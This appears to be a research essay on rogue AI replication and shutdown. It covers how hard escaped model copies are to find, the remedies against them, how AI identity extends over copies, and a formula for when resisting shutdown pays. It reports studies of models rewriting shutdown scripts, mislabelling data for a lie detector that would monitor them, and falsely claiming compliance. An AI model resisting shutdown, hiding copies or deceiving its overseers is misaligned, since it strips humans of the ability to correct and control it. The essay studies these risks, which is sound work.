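By late 2025, METR was giving replication more prominence. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named replication as one of two main developments that could lead to an AI takeover, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research. METR still thought it very unlikely that agents developed over the next six months could get and defend the resources they would need. It expected evading police and fraud investigators to require much more reliability than models had. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

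The period covered by that forecast ended in spring 2026. Since then, agents have broken into real companies' systems and, in tests, transferred working models from one machine to the next. Both are evidence that the early steps have become easier. But none of these agents had to pay for computing power and stay hidden for months, which is the step METR most doubted agents could manage.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a speculative scenario from 2025, described about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, most of them earning money. No self-sustaining population is publicly known, so the scenario was at least too early.

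### The odds of finding every copy

Suppose an escaped model has 20 copies and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, investigators would need a 99.7% chance of finding each. With 90 copies and a 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is about 1%.

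Assuming independence is pessimistic, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 hid in the same way, and investigators had a 95% chance of working out how, they would have a 95% chance of catching all of them. The true figure is probably somewhere between that and the figure for independent copies. Researchers could run the developer's archived copy in isolation to see where it tends to hide and how it responds to a search, although the escaped copies might behave differently if they had different notes or instructions.

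The calculation also assumes that the number of copies stays the same during the search. If they are multiplying, the result depends on how long each copy survives:

net growth rate = (ln 2 ÷ doubling time) − (1 ÷ average lifetime)

The doubling time here is how long the copies would take to double in number if nobody removed any. With a doubling time of three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's guess that replicating small models would double over days, the number of copies falls only if they last less than about 4.3 days on average. The table starts from 1,000 copies.

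| Average lifetime of a copy | What happens to the population | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Halves every 2.6 days | Probably none |
| 3 days | Halves every 6.8 days | About 50 |
| 4.3 days | Stays level | About 1,000 |
| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days | About 51,000 |
| No removals | Doubles every 3 days | About 1 million |

Suppose the population of escaped copies doubles every three days when left alone. If the police cut the average lifetime of a copy to ten days, which would be an impressive result, the population would still grow about fiftyfold in a month. If one big raid removed 95% of the copies in a day and nobody followed it up, the population would be back to its old size in 13 days.

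The formula leaves out limits on hardware. Growth slows once the copies have used up the machines they can easily break into or afford to rent, so the population may never reach the million shown in the last row. A million copies of a 122-billion-weight model would need two million data-centre GPUs.

Other omissions make the table too optimistic. It treats the average lifetime as fixed, but investigators can handle only so many cases at once, so copies may last longer as their number grows. Investigators also find the easiest copies first, and the remaining ones are better hidden than average. Copies stored unused on a disk can last indefinitely, and one of them could restart the growth.

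Escaped copies can make more copies, so a few hours at the start can matter more than weeks of work later. OpenAI has rebuilt its response system since its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that staff who get an alert must now pause the agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such an early warning would help most while the model was still on OpenAI's own servers or had reached only one outside machine.

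### Worms and botnets that survived

Computer worms show that the last copies of a program can survive a determined clean-up for a long time. Conficker began to spread in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Each day, the worm used the date to generate 250 web addresses, which infected machines checked for new instructions.

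A group of companies and researchers worked out the formula and blocked the addresses in advance. Within weeks, the worm's creators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group blocked most of those too, with help from the organisations that run internet domains around the world, and its creators eventually abandoned the worm.

That did not clean the infected computers. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years later. Several countries had set up centres to help people clean their computers, but these had made no visible difference.

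Those machines did little harm because nobody was sending them instructions, so the operation was a success by the usual standard for botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The same approach would work less well against an AI, because a copy that runs its own weights can decide what to do next without a distant operator. It could still do harm after its communications were cut.

Botnets can also come back if the people who run them stay free. Police from several countries seized the servers of the Emotet botnet in January 2021 and used them to send infected machines an update that removed the program. Emotet was spreading again by November. An escaped AI could act as its own operator, and an archived copy of its weights on a forgotten server would be enough for it to start again.

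In some ways, AI models are much easier to fight than worms. The Conficker worm was a file of well under a megabyte that ran on almost any Windows computer. The model that Palisade's agents copied was more than 100,000 times larger and needed data-centre GPUs, so investigators looking for a model of that size could ignore nearly all the world's computers. Small models that run on cheap devices are harder to find, but they are slower and less capable.

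The main advantage of an AI copy is that it can adapt. Conficker's developers took weeks to respond to the blocked addresses, while a capable model might change its methods in an hour. Copies could also try different methods, so that a defence that stopped one would not stop the rest.

It is unclear how long an AI-driven worm would stay hidden. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide traces of their worm's activity or limit its network traffic. A real attacker would add such features, but would also face defences that the test network lacked.

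### Account checks, chip controls and patches

The available remedies differ a great deal in how much they reach and how fast they work.

| Remedy | What it reaches | Speed | Damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | One customer's rented copies | Minutes, once someone knows the account | Very low |
| Stricter customer checks | New rentals at companies that take part | Months or years to introduce | Some cost and loss of privacy |
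| Chips that need a licence | Chips made with the feature | Years to introduce, then fast | High if someone abuses it or it fails |
| Patching | Machines that are not yet infected | Days to months | Low |
| Cutting power to a data centre | Everything at one site | Minutes to hours | High, but local |
| Shutting down the internet | Communication between copies | Hours to days, if it works at all | Severe and worldwide |
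| Hunter programs | Any machine they can get into | Unknown | Unknown |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unprotected electronics below | Immediate | Catastrophic |

Cloud companies could do the most to switch off escaped copies, and with the least damage, because they own the machines they rent out. But they would first have to work out which customer is an escaped AI, which is hard because ordinary customers also run language models on rented GPUs. Requiring a real, traceable person or company behind each account would help. Nearly every cloud company would have to do this, since a copy needs only one that doesn't, and some rent out powerful servers with almost no checks. A copy could also pay a person to open the account.

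The companies' incentives may be a problem too. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, a cloud provider works out that one of its customers is a highly capable AI. Reporting this to the authorities would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them. The incentive is realistic, but governments could reduce it fairly cheaply by paying for such reports and compensating companies for seized equipment.

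Controls on chips could reach escaped copies that never rent computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that the great majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records.

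These facts give more hope of limiting a rogue population than of eliminating it. If 99% of computing power were monitored, an escaped model could never compete with the leading companies, but the remaining 1% could still run a great many copies. Barnett argues that to stop a dangerous model that already exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, which is much harder than monitoring the huge clusters used for training. He therefore thinks it would be far easier never to train such a model.

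The Center for a New American Security proposed chips that need a licence to run, which could stop even copies that nobody had found. Versions of the technology exist, but according to Axios, the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and all the countries with access to advanced chips would have to take part. Chips already in use would keep running without licences for years. Whoever controlled the licences, or hacked the licensing system, could also switch off chips used by hospitals, banks or a rival country's companies.

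Patching slows the spread by leaving fewer machines to break into, but people are slow to install patches. Guan and colleagues note that a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been available for months before the worms struck in 2017, and NotPetya still caused more than $10 billion in damage. A worm that acts on new security advisories, as theirs did, would leave even less time to patch. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders use the same kind of agent to find and repair flaws first, and divide their networks so one infected machine can reach fewer others. Neither measure removes a copy from a machine it already controls.

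### Options for a global emergency

Most of these remedies need many companies and governments to act together, and nobody is responsible for coordinating them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no party could enforce a shutdown across a replicating population of agents once it had escaped. It also warns that a company could have a "shadow population" of agents it believes it has switched off, and that other people could still trace those agents' actions back to the company.

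*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran to test how officials might respond. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

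Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively by then. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down infected systems, and said the United States had neither worked one out nor built the means to carry it out. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so identifying the attacker delayed everything else. The exercises provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is, because the organisers decided in advance how far the agents had spread.

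*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if copies had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and the use of other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

To create an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics, the United States would detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. The detonations would also look like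 a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with nuclear weapons of their own.

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. One way is for the largest networks to all withdraw the routes that other networks use to reach them. Vermeer thinks this would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States. Another way is to shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses instead.

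The government could also disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some.

None of these methods would delete any copies. A copy on a machine with its own GPU would keep running, although it could no longer earn money online, and a copy spread over many household devices would probably stop. People would then have to find the copies still running without using the internet, while hospitals, payment systems and much else were failing.

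The third option is to send other programs after the copies. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread through the same machines and use up their computing power, and hunter programs, which would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunters would have an important advantage, because a government could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines. But a program that can break into any computer and outwit a capable AI might itself get out of control, and restrictions to prevent this could make it too weak for the job. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the other two but highly speculative.

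Vermeer concludes overall that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. That seems right, but it applies to a narrow case. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that needed long coordination with other countries. He thinks planning with other countries before a crisis would make better responses possible. The ordinary tools could be quite effective against a few dozen copies in known places.

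### Whether an outdated copy matters

An escaped copy's weights stay the same while newer models keep improving. After a year or two, the police and security companies would have much better models and far more GPUs to run them on. Leike made a similar argument, predicting that an escaped model would struggle to keep up with the leading labs. If he is right, a few surviving copies might be no more dangerous than the last million machines infected with the Conficker worm, and nobody would need to find them all.

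The argument works well for harms that depend on beating an opponent. A two-year-old model would probably do badly at breaking into a bank that uses a new model to check its defences, and worse at taking over a country. The argument does not work for harms whose difficulty is fixed, such as help with making a biological weapon, unless people also improve their defences against the weapon. It also fails for the first months after an escape, when the copy is still nearly as capable as the newest models.

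A rogue agent could also replace its old weights with a newer model. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, after a stronger model's weights leak, most of the rogue population soon switches to it. The original model would then have mostly disappeared without anyone shutting it down, but the danger would have grown.

An agent might also try to train a better model. For this reason, Barnett counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous even if they could do little direct harm. Training is harder to hide than inference, though. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. In the table of incomes above, the income from 5% of all business email fraud would rent about 11,000 GPUs of an older type, and the agents would have to use all of them for training. Agents renting that many GPUs would find it hard to pass as an ordinary customer. Progress in training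 methods could lower the requirement, and Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is much more pessimistic, warning that if even one powerful AI escapes, people may never regain control. It cites North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as an example of how a rogue AI might fund its growth. But North Korea also has territory, an army and a government that protects its hackers from arrest. An escaped AI would have none of these at first, unless a state sheltered it.

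### Models that need a whole data centre

The search would be much easier if a model were so large that only a few data centres could run it. Today's leading models are probably not that large. Even a model with 5 trillion weights could run on about 125 GPUs, which would cost about $270,000 a month at $3 an hour each. With each weight compressed to half a byte, the model would fit on 32 GPUs. Many companies and universities have that much hardware.

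A model that needed 10,000 GPUs to run at all would be easier to find and switch off. Such a cluster draws more than 10 megawatts, and its owner, its power company and probably its government all know where it is. Officials could check a short list of sites instead of searching for an unknown number of copies. Once they found the right site, they could cut its power within hours, though this would interrupt everyone else using it. The copy also couldn't move elsewhere without somebody noticing.

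Switching off a copy could still be difficult if its owner refused. A state that had stolen the model might run it in its own data centre, where other governments could easily find it but could not forcibly stop it without sabotage or an attack. Threats or negotiations might work better, and the state might switch it off voluntarily if it came to believe the model was dangerous.

Even then, the file would remain. It could become usable on smaller clusters as chips gained more memory and people found better ways to compress it. Governments could agree to delete all their copies, but Barnett warns that they may be unable to prove to each other that they have. Each would then have a reason to keep a copy in case the others had kept theirs.

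## Which copies an AI treats as itself

If nobody can find every escaped copy, an AI facing shutdown may expect one of them to keep running. Whether this makes shutdown less of a loss for the AI depends on what its goals refer to.

An AI has a goal, as the term is used here, if it reliably acts to bring something about and tries another way when one fails. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "goal" in the same way, and its account doesn't require an AI to be conscious.

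### Indexical and shared goals

Suppose two instances of the same model are each trying to repair a hospital's booking system. If each wants the system to work again, no matter which of them repairs it, they have a shared goal. If each wants to be the one that repairs it, each has an indexical goal. The name comes from "indexicals", words such as "I" and "here" whose reference depends on who uses them. Arbel and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to climb Mount Kilimanjaro and doesn't consider that goal achieved when a friend reaches the top. They think an AI trained to be helpful might likewise want to be the one that helps the user, and not merely want the user to get help.

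If each instance has an 80% chance of finding the repair, independently of the other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. If the hospital switches one off, the chance of a repair falls to 80%, a loss of 16 percentage points for an instance with a shared goal. Without a copy, the chance would have fallen from 80% to zero. An instance with an indexical goal has no chance of success once it is off, whatever the copy does. That goal might also give it a reason to prefer that the hospital switch the copy off first, since the copy could finish the repair before it does.

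Copies can replace each other on a task that needs doing only once, but shutting one down can still set back an open-ended goal they share. If the goal is to repair as many systems as possible, two instances do about twice as much work as one, so shutting one down loses as much work as it would if the other had never existed. An AI with such a goal has a reason to keep every instance running.

### Parfit and Lewis on duplication

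Philosophers were arguing about copied people long before anyone could copy an AI. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body, and that both people wake up with his character and apparent memories. He can hardly be just one of them, because neither has a better claim to be him. It would also be strange to call the operation death, since he would have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other.

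He answers that his relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even if he is not identical to either. Regarding the operation as death would be like regarding taking a drug that doubled your lifespan as death. The only difference is that after the operation, the extra years run at the same time.

A later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity*, describes a case closer to that of an escaped copy. A machine on Earth scans a traveller's body and destroys it, and another machine builds a perfect replica on Mars. Some people think the traveller wakes up on Mars, while others think the traveller has died. In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive. Parfit suggests we may then agree that the replica is somebody else, just as two billiard balls can be exactly alike without being the same ball. The second version matches a model that copies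 its weights elsewhere and keeps running.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, agrees that mental continuity is what matters but argues that identity matters too, because neither occurs without the other. On his view, there were two people all along, who shared a body and every thought until the surgeons divided them. Before the division, neither could want his own survival in particular, because any such thought belonged to both. They could only want at least one of them to survive (the weak desire) or both of them to survive (the strong desire).

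Lewis illustrates this with survival insurance, an idea from a novel. A company records a customer's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. This satisfies the weak desire but not the strong one. He argues that anyone who would be fairly content with such a policy mostly has the weak desire.

An archived copy offers an AI very similar insurance. But Lewis's argument covers only desires that precede the split. An instance that has been running separately from its copy has its own thoughts, and it could want to survive as that particular instance without contradicting the argument. An AI about to be shut down will usually be in that position.

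### Why shared goals avoid the identity question

An AI with a shared goal only has to predict whether something will bring about the outcome it wants, so it doesn't need to know whether Parfit or Lewis is right. If the goal is a working booking system, a rival company's model or a human engineer would do as well as a copy, while an exact copy that spends its time writing advertisements wouldn't help.

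The question of which copies are the AI itself arises only for indexical goals, which refer to the AI that holds them. It may have no correct answer. Parfit observed in 1971 that nobody thinks the question "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer. If there is no correct answer for AI copies, there is no reason to expect more intelligent AIs to agree about which copies are themselves. Their views will probably depend on their training and instructions, which developers can influence.

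### Whether escaped weights are an escape for the agent

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, use the distinction to question the common worry that an AI will self-exfiltrate, copying out its weights so that it can "live on" and pursue its goals. This works only if the copy pursues the same goals and its success counts toward the original's. The agent may consist of more than its weights, such as its memory, its current conversation or a group of subagents. Even if the weights were enough, the AI's goals might be indexical, in which case the copy would be a separate agent whose success would not fulfill the original's goals. They conclude that it is "far from clear" that exfiltrating the weights would amount to an escape.

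Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals, using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, the twins are two agents. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one, or its sanctions will be misdirected. By this test, a thousand instances with a shared goal are a single agent, and if one copy escapes, that agent has escaped. They also cite a Palisade test as a sign that some models care about their copies. In that test, models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again.

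This argument is about an AI's reasons for escaping. An escaped copy is just as dangerous whether or not the instance that sent it regarded it as itself. An AI might also send out its weights because it was wrong about what the copy would do.

How well the argument works depends on what happens to the copy and on where the original's goals came from. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI's goals to six sources: training data, training meant to shape its values, training on tasks with checkable answers, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the environment. Only the effects of the first three are in the weights.

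**An exact copy** has the same weights, instructions, memory and conversation. The last three are text and add very little to the file size, so an agent that can send out its weights can easily send them too. The copy will continue to pursue a shared goal. It will also inherit an indexical goal word for word, but the "I" in that goal will refer to the copy, so the two instances will have different goals. For exact copies, the argument therefore depends entirely on the goals being indexical.

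**A copy with a different prompt** is the likely result of a theft, because the thief will want the model for their own work. If the original's goal came from its instructions, the copy won't have it unless the original passes the instructions on, as each copy did in Palisade's four-country chain. If the goal came from training, the copy probably still has it. People are most likely to need a last resort when training has left a model with a hidden bad tendency, and copying the weights copies that tendency too. The argument is therefore least reassuring in those cases, unless the hidden goal is indexical.

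**A retrained copy** has different weights from the original. A thief who trains away a model's refusals may leave its other goals in place, while someone who trains it for a new purpose may replace them. It is hard to say when the old agent ends. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. Parfit considers cases in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's body, and doubts that there is a sharp line between being that person and being someone else. If the link between copies is a shared goal, it matters only whether that goal survived the retraining. If the retraining reversed it, the copy would work against the original and leave it worse off than if there were no copy.

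The table shows when a copy's survival would help the instance that sent it.

| Goal of the original | Exact copy | Different prompt | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, learned in training | Yes | Probably | Only if the goal survived |
| Shared, taken from its instructions | Yes | Only if the new prompt includes it | Only if it gets and follows the same instructions |
| Indexical, where "I" means this instance | No | No | No |
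| Indexical, where "I" means these weights | Yes | Only if it still pursues the goal | No |

### What models say they are

Researchers have begun to test which of these boundaries models adopt. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish six in *The Artificial Self* (2026). Loi (2026) lists them in *This Is So Claude!* as the weights, the instance, a collective, the lineage of related models, the character, and the whole system around the model. Douglas and colleagues used system prompts to give models different boundaries, then measured the effect on a test of misaligned behaviour and on the identities the models said they preferred. Hao and Ho (2026) report in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that Douglas and colleagues argue that changing a model's boundary can affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals.

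Loi points out that a model's willingness to adopt a boundary around what counts as itself does not show that the boundary is real. This matters less for shutdown than for philosophy, because an AI's behaviour depends on the boundary it acts on, even a mistaken one.

Shutdown would be particularly difficult if an AI identified with its character, because it could regard itself as having survived even after the developer had erased every copy of its weights. Loi notes that another model can imitate Claude successfully, so the same character can appear in different systems. According to Hao and Ho, Douglas and colleagues also showed that a fine-tuned persona can direct its own replication into fresh weights. Investigators searching for the original weights file would not recognise the new one.

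Hao and Ho ran the more detailed experiment. They trained separate versions of five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, each to give one answer to what "I" refers to, which was either its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist. The researchers filtered out anything that expressed a wish, a value or an intention, so nothing in the dialogues suggested that ceasing to exist was bad.

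The training still changed what the models chose. When a maintainer proposed replacing the weights and deleting every copy of the old ones, versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. Versions that identified with their instance were 52 points more likely to refuse a restart that would end the running process. The models did not become more resistant to change in general, and many became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with.

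Other questions were about copies. The table shows the average percentages across the five models. In the shutdown questions, the maintainer would end the model's process, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement.

| What "I" means to the model | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts shutdown, identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown, unrelated AI takes over | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated AI |
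|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 | 0 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 | 19 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 16 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 | 25 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 13 |

The untrained models are the best guide to models in ordinary use. They almost never said that an identical copy was themselves, and they accepted shutdown slightly less often when a copy would take over than when an unrelated AI would. These answers give no sign that having a copy take over makes models more willing to accept shutdown by default. The averages are rough, however, because gpt-oss-120b gave a decision in only 20 of its 64 responses to each version of the shutdown question.

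The trained versions show that a developer could change this. A model that identifies with its weights readily accepts the end of one instance if another copy survives, which makes ordinary shutdowns easier. But it strongly resists the deletion of every copy and is more willing to approve extra ones. A model that identifies with its instance is less keen on copies but rejects almost any shutdown, so neither model would be good to rely on in an emergency.

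Hao and Ho regard the models' greater approval of copying themselves as their most important result for alignment, but much of the increase had little to do with self-interest. In the versions that identified with their weights, approval of self-copying rose from 15% to 53%, and approval of copying an unrelated AI rose from 0% to 29%. The gap between the two is the better measure of self-interest, and it grew by only 9 points. Across the four identities that allow for copies, it grew by 5 to 12 points.

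Some versions also extended their identity to new models. Hao and Ho told each model that it was building its successor and let it choose how to train the successor. The untrained models chose a successor that would follow the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose one less than half the time, and in 43% to 48% of responses they trained the successor as a continuation of themselves. If a developer replaces such a model, the old model may have influenced the new one.

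### From stated preferences to conduct

All of these results come from multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions. The models had no tools and no access to their weights, and Hao and Ho do not claim that the preferences would carry over into action. Approving a proposed copy is also much easier than making one. Still, a few statements about identity can change what a model says it would accept, which is a reason to test whether they also change what it does.

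Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, compared what AI models said with what they did. They gave 15 models simulated tools and had a simulated human ask each one to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. The models tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26% of 6,944 episodes. In only 43% of those episodes did the model's words match its actions. In 35%, it promised to take the necessary step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step it had not taken.

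The 43% figure leaves out the episodes in which models simply complied, so it does not mean that models are usually dishonest about shutdown. It does mean that a model's agreement to be shut down is weak evidence that it will comply. The same caution applies to the 95% approval among Hao and Ho's goal-identified versions.

Some of the conduct looked indexical, meaning that it depended on whether the agent itself was affected. In one pair of scenarios, an agent labelled transcripts for training a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive ones in 21% of cases when the detector would monitor the agent itself, compared with 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human. Other conduct looked more like concern for an outcome. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. An agent with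 that concern would need to back up the notes but would have no particular reason to copy itself.

There is less evidence about how models treat their own copies. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to shut down a related agent, such as a subagent or another instance of the same model, the agents that resisted usually intervened directly, for example by cancelling the shutdown. The published figure of 70% combines several kinds of related agent, so it doesn't show whether exact copies get special treatment.

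*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. AI agents typically betrayed each other, but cooperated more when told that the other agent was more similar to them. They may have done so without seeing the other agent as themselves, since an agent that expects a near-copy to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate. Copies with purely indexical goals might therefore still help one another avoid shutdown.

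## Whether a stored copy weakens the motive to resist shutdown

The main argument for expecting AIs to resist shutdown is that an AI with a goal can do more to achieve it while running, whether or not it wants to live. An archived copy might weaken the motive to resist, because the AI could run again later and continue pursuing its goal.

### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 paper on the "basic drives" of AI systems. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website Self-Aware Systems, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Because an unplugged robot wins no games, a robot that picks whatever leads to the most wins will try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it any wish to survive.

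In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the argument to a wide range of goals. An AI that doesn't value survival for its own sake would still usually have a reason to survive, because it can work towards its goal only while it exists.

Bostrom thought software was a special case, though, because a program that can easily make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve one particular implementation. It would have more reason to preserve its goals, since a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. A commentary published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, explains this ranking by saying that an AI's need to survive depends heavily on its final goal, while its need to keep that goal does not.

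Other philosophers doubt that the argument shows much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what an AI with randomly selected desires would tend to do. Gallow found that it would tend to preserve its desires, as Bostrom expected, and to prefer choices that leave less to chance, but found no general tendency towards self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so shutdown might hinder one of them without giving the AI a reason, on balance, to resist. These are good objections to treating resistance as inevitable, but an AI with one dominant goal would still have a motive to resist.

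### When resistance pays

Suppose an AI has to choose between accepting a shutdown and resisting it. Let V be the value to the AI, judged by its own goal, of continuing to run, and r the share of V that a later revival would still secure. Let q be the chance that resistance works and c the cost of trying. If the AI accepts, it gets rV. If it resists, it gets V with probability q and rV otherwise, minus the cost. It does better by resisting when:

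q(1 − r)V > c

If V = 100, q = 0.3 and c = 10, an AI that expects deletion (r = 0) gains 30 by resisting and loses 10, so it resists. If revival would instead secure 80% of the value (r = 0.8), resisting gains only 6, so the AI accepts shutdown. Resisting stops being worthwhile when r reaches two-thirds.

The table shows how high r must be before the AI accepts shutdown, with V still at 100.

| Chance that resistance works | If trying costs 10 | If trying costs 1 |
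|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% (accepts even deletion) | 90% |
| 30% | 67% | 97% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% |

Storing a copy weakens the motive to resist shutdown most in AIs that would probably fail if they resisted. A very capable AI that could resist easily would accept shutdown only if revival restored nearly everything it had lost.

Two theorems about shutdown fit this pattern. Thorstad sets out one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, about agents that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button. If an agent's preferences satisfy six assumptions and it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley's agent has no objection to interference in itself, so c is zero, and any r below 1 is too low to stop it from resisting. The other theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is that avoiding shutdown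 is optimal on average for most goals. Zhang and colleagues note that this theorem applies where shutdown is a terminal state, one that cuts off every other outcome. An archived copy makes that assumption false if the developer might really run it again.

### What revival would have to preserve

The share r is roughly the product of three numbers: the chance that anyone revives the AI, the chance that its goals survive until then, and the share of the original value it could still achieve once revived. If each is 90%, r is 73%, just enough for the AI in the example to accept shutdown, but if each is 80%, r falls to 51% and the AI resists.

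The timing of revival matters most for short tasks. An agent that has to repair a hospital's booking system by Friday gains nothing from being restored next year. An AI with a longer-term goal could wait, but people and newer AIs would have shaped the world without it in the meantime.

The goals may not survive either. A developer that shut a model down because of its goals would probably retrain it before using it again. If the retrained model worked against the old goals, r would be negative, and the AI would have more reason to resist shutdown than if it expected to be deleted.

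Often, the developer will never run the stored model again. OpenAI moved the weights of the research model that broke into Hugging Face to restricted storage, but that doesn't mean it plans to let the model finish what it was doing. If a developer does run a dangerous model again, it will probably do so to study the model in isolation. So nobody will revive a model with a dangerous goal so that it can pursue that goal, and an intelligent model could work this out.

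Keeping a stored copy may weaken the motive to resist shutdown in an AI that wants to exist, since it might not mind being stored for ten years. It may do little for an AI that wants a particular outcome, such as controlling a company or stopping a rival model from replacing it, because that AI would lose most of what it cares about as soon as it was shut down.

The archive also has to preserve what the AI cares about. An AI whose goals refer to its own running instance would gain nothing from stored weights alone. Even if the developer also saved its conversation and notes, it might not regard a restarted process as itself.

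An escaped copy can also raise r, because it may keep working towards a shared goal even if the AI that was shut down is never revived. An AI with such a copy might accept shutdown calmly, which would be a bad sign.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, which also ran the hacking and replication tests, conducted the best-known experiments on shutdown resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of simple maths problems on a test machine, where the model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a script that shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it got around the script, for example by rewriting it, and went on to answer more problems.

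Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. That isn't very surprising, since they had a task and no instruction to abandon it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when it added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

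Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported a more alarming figure. It said stricter instructions raised Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown from 93% to 97%. This probably differs from the earlier figure because the instruction was in a different place. Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message.

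Palisade also tried telling models that they would never run again after the shutdown. This part of the study is the most relevant to storage because it amounts to setting r to zero. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* singled out the phrase as a trigger for disobedience. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as modest and limited to models that already resisted. One would expect a modest effect if the models cared mainly about the maths problems, since revival a month later would not help them finish the problems and losing the chance of it would matter little to them.

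### Unclear instructions or a drive to finish

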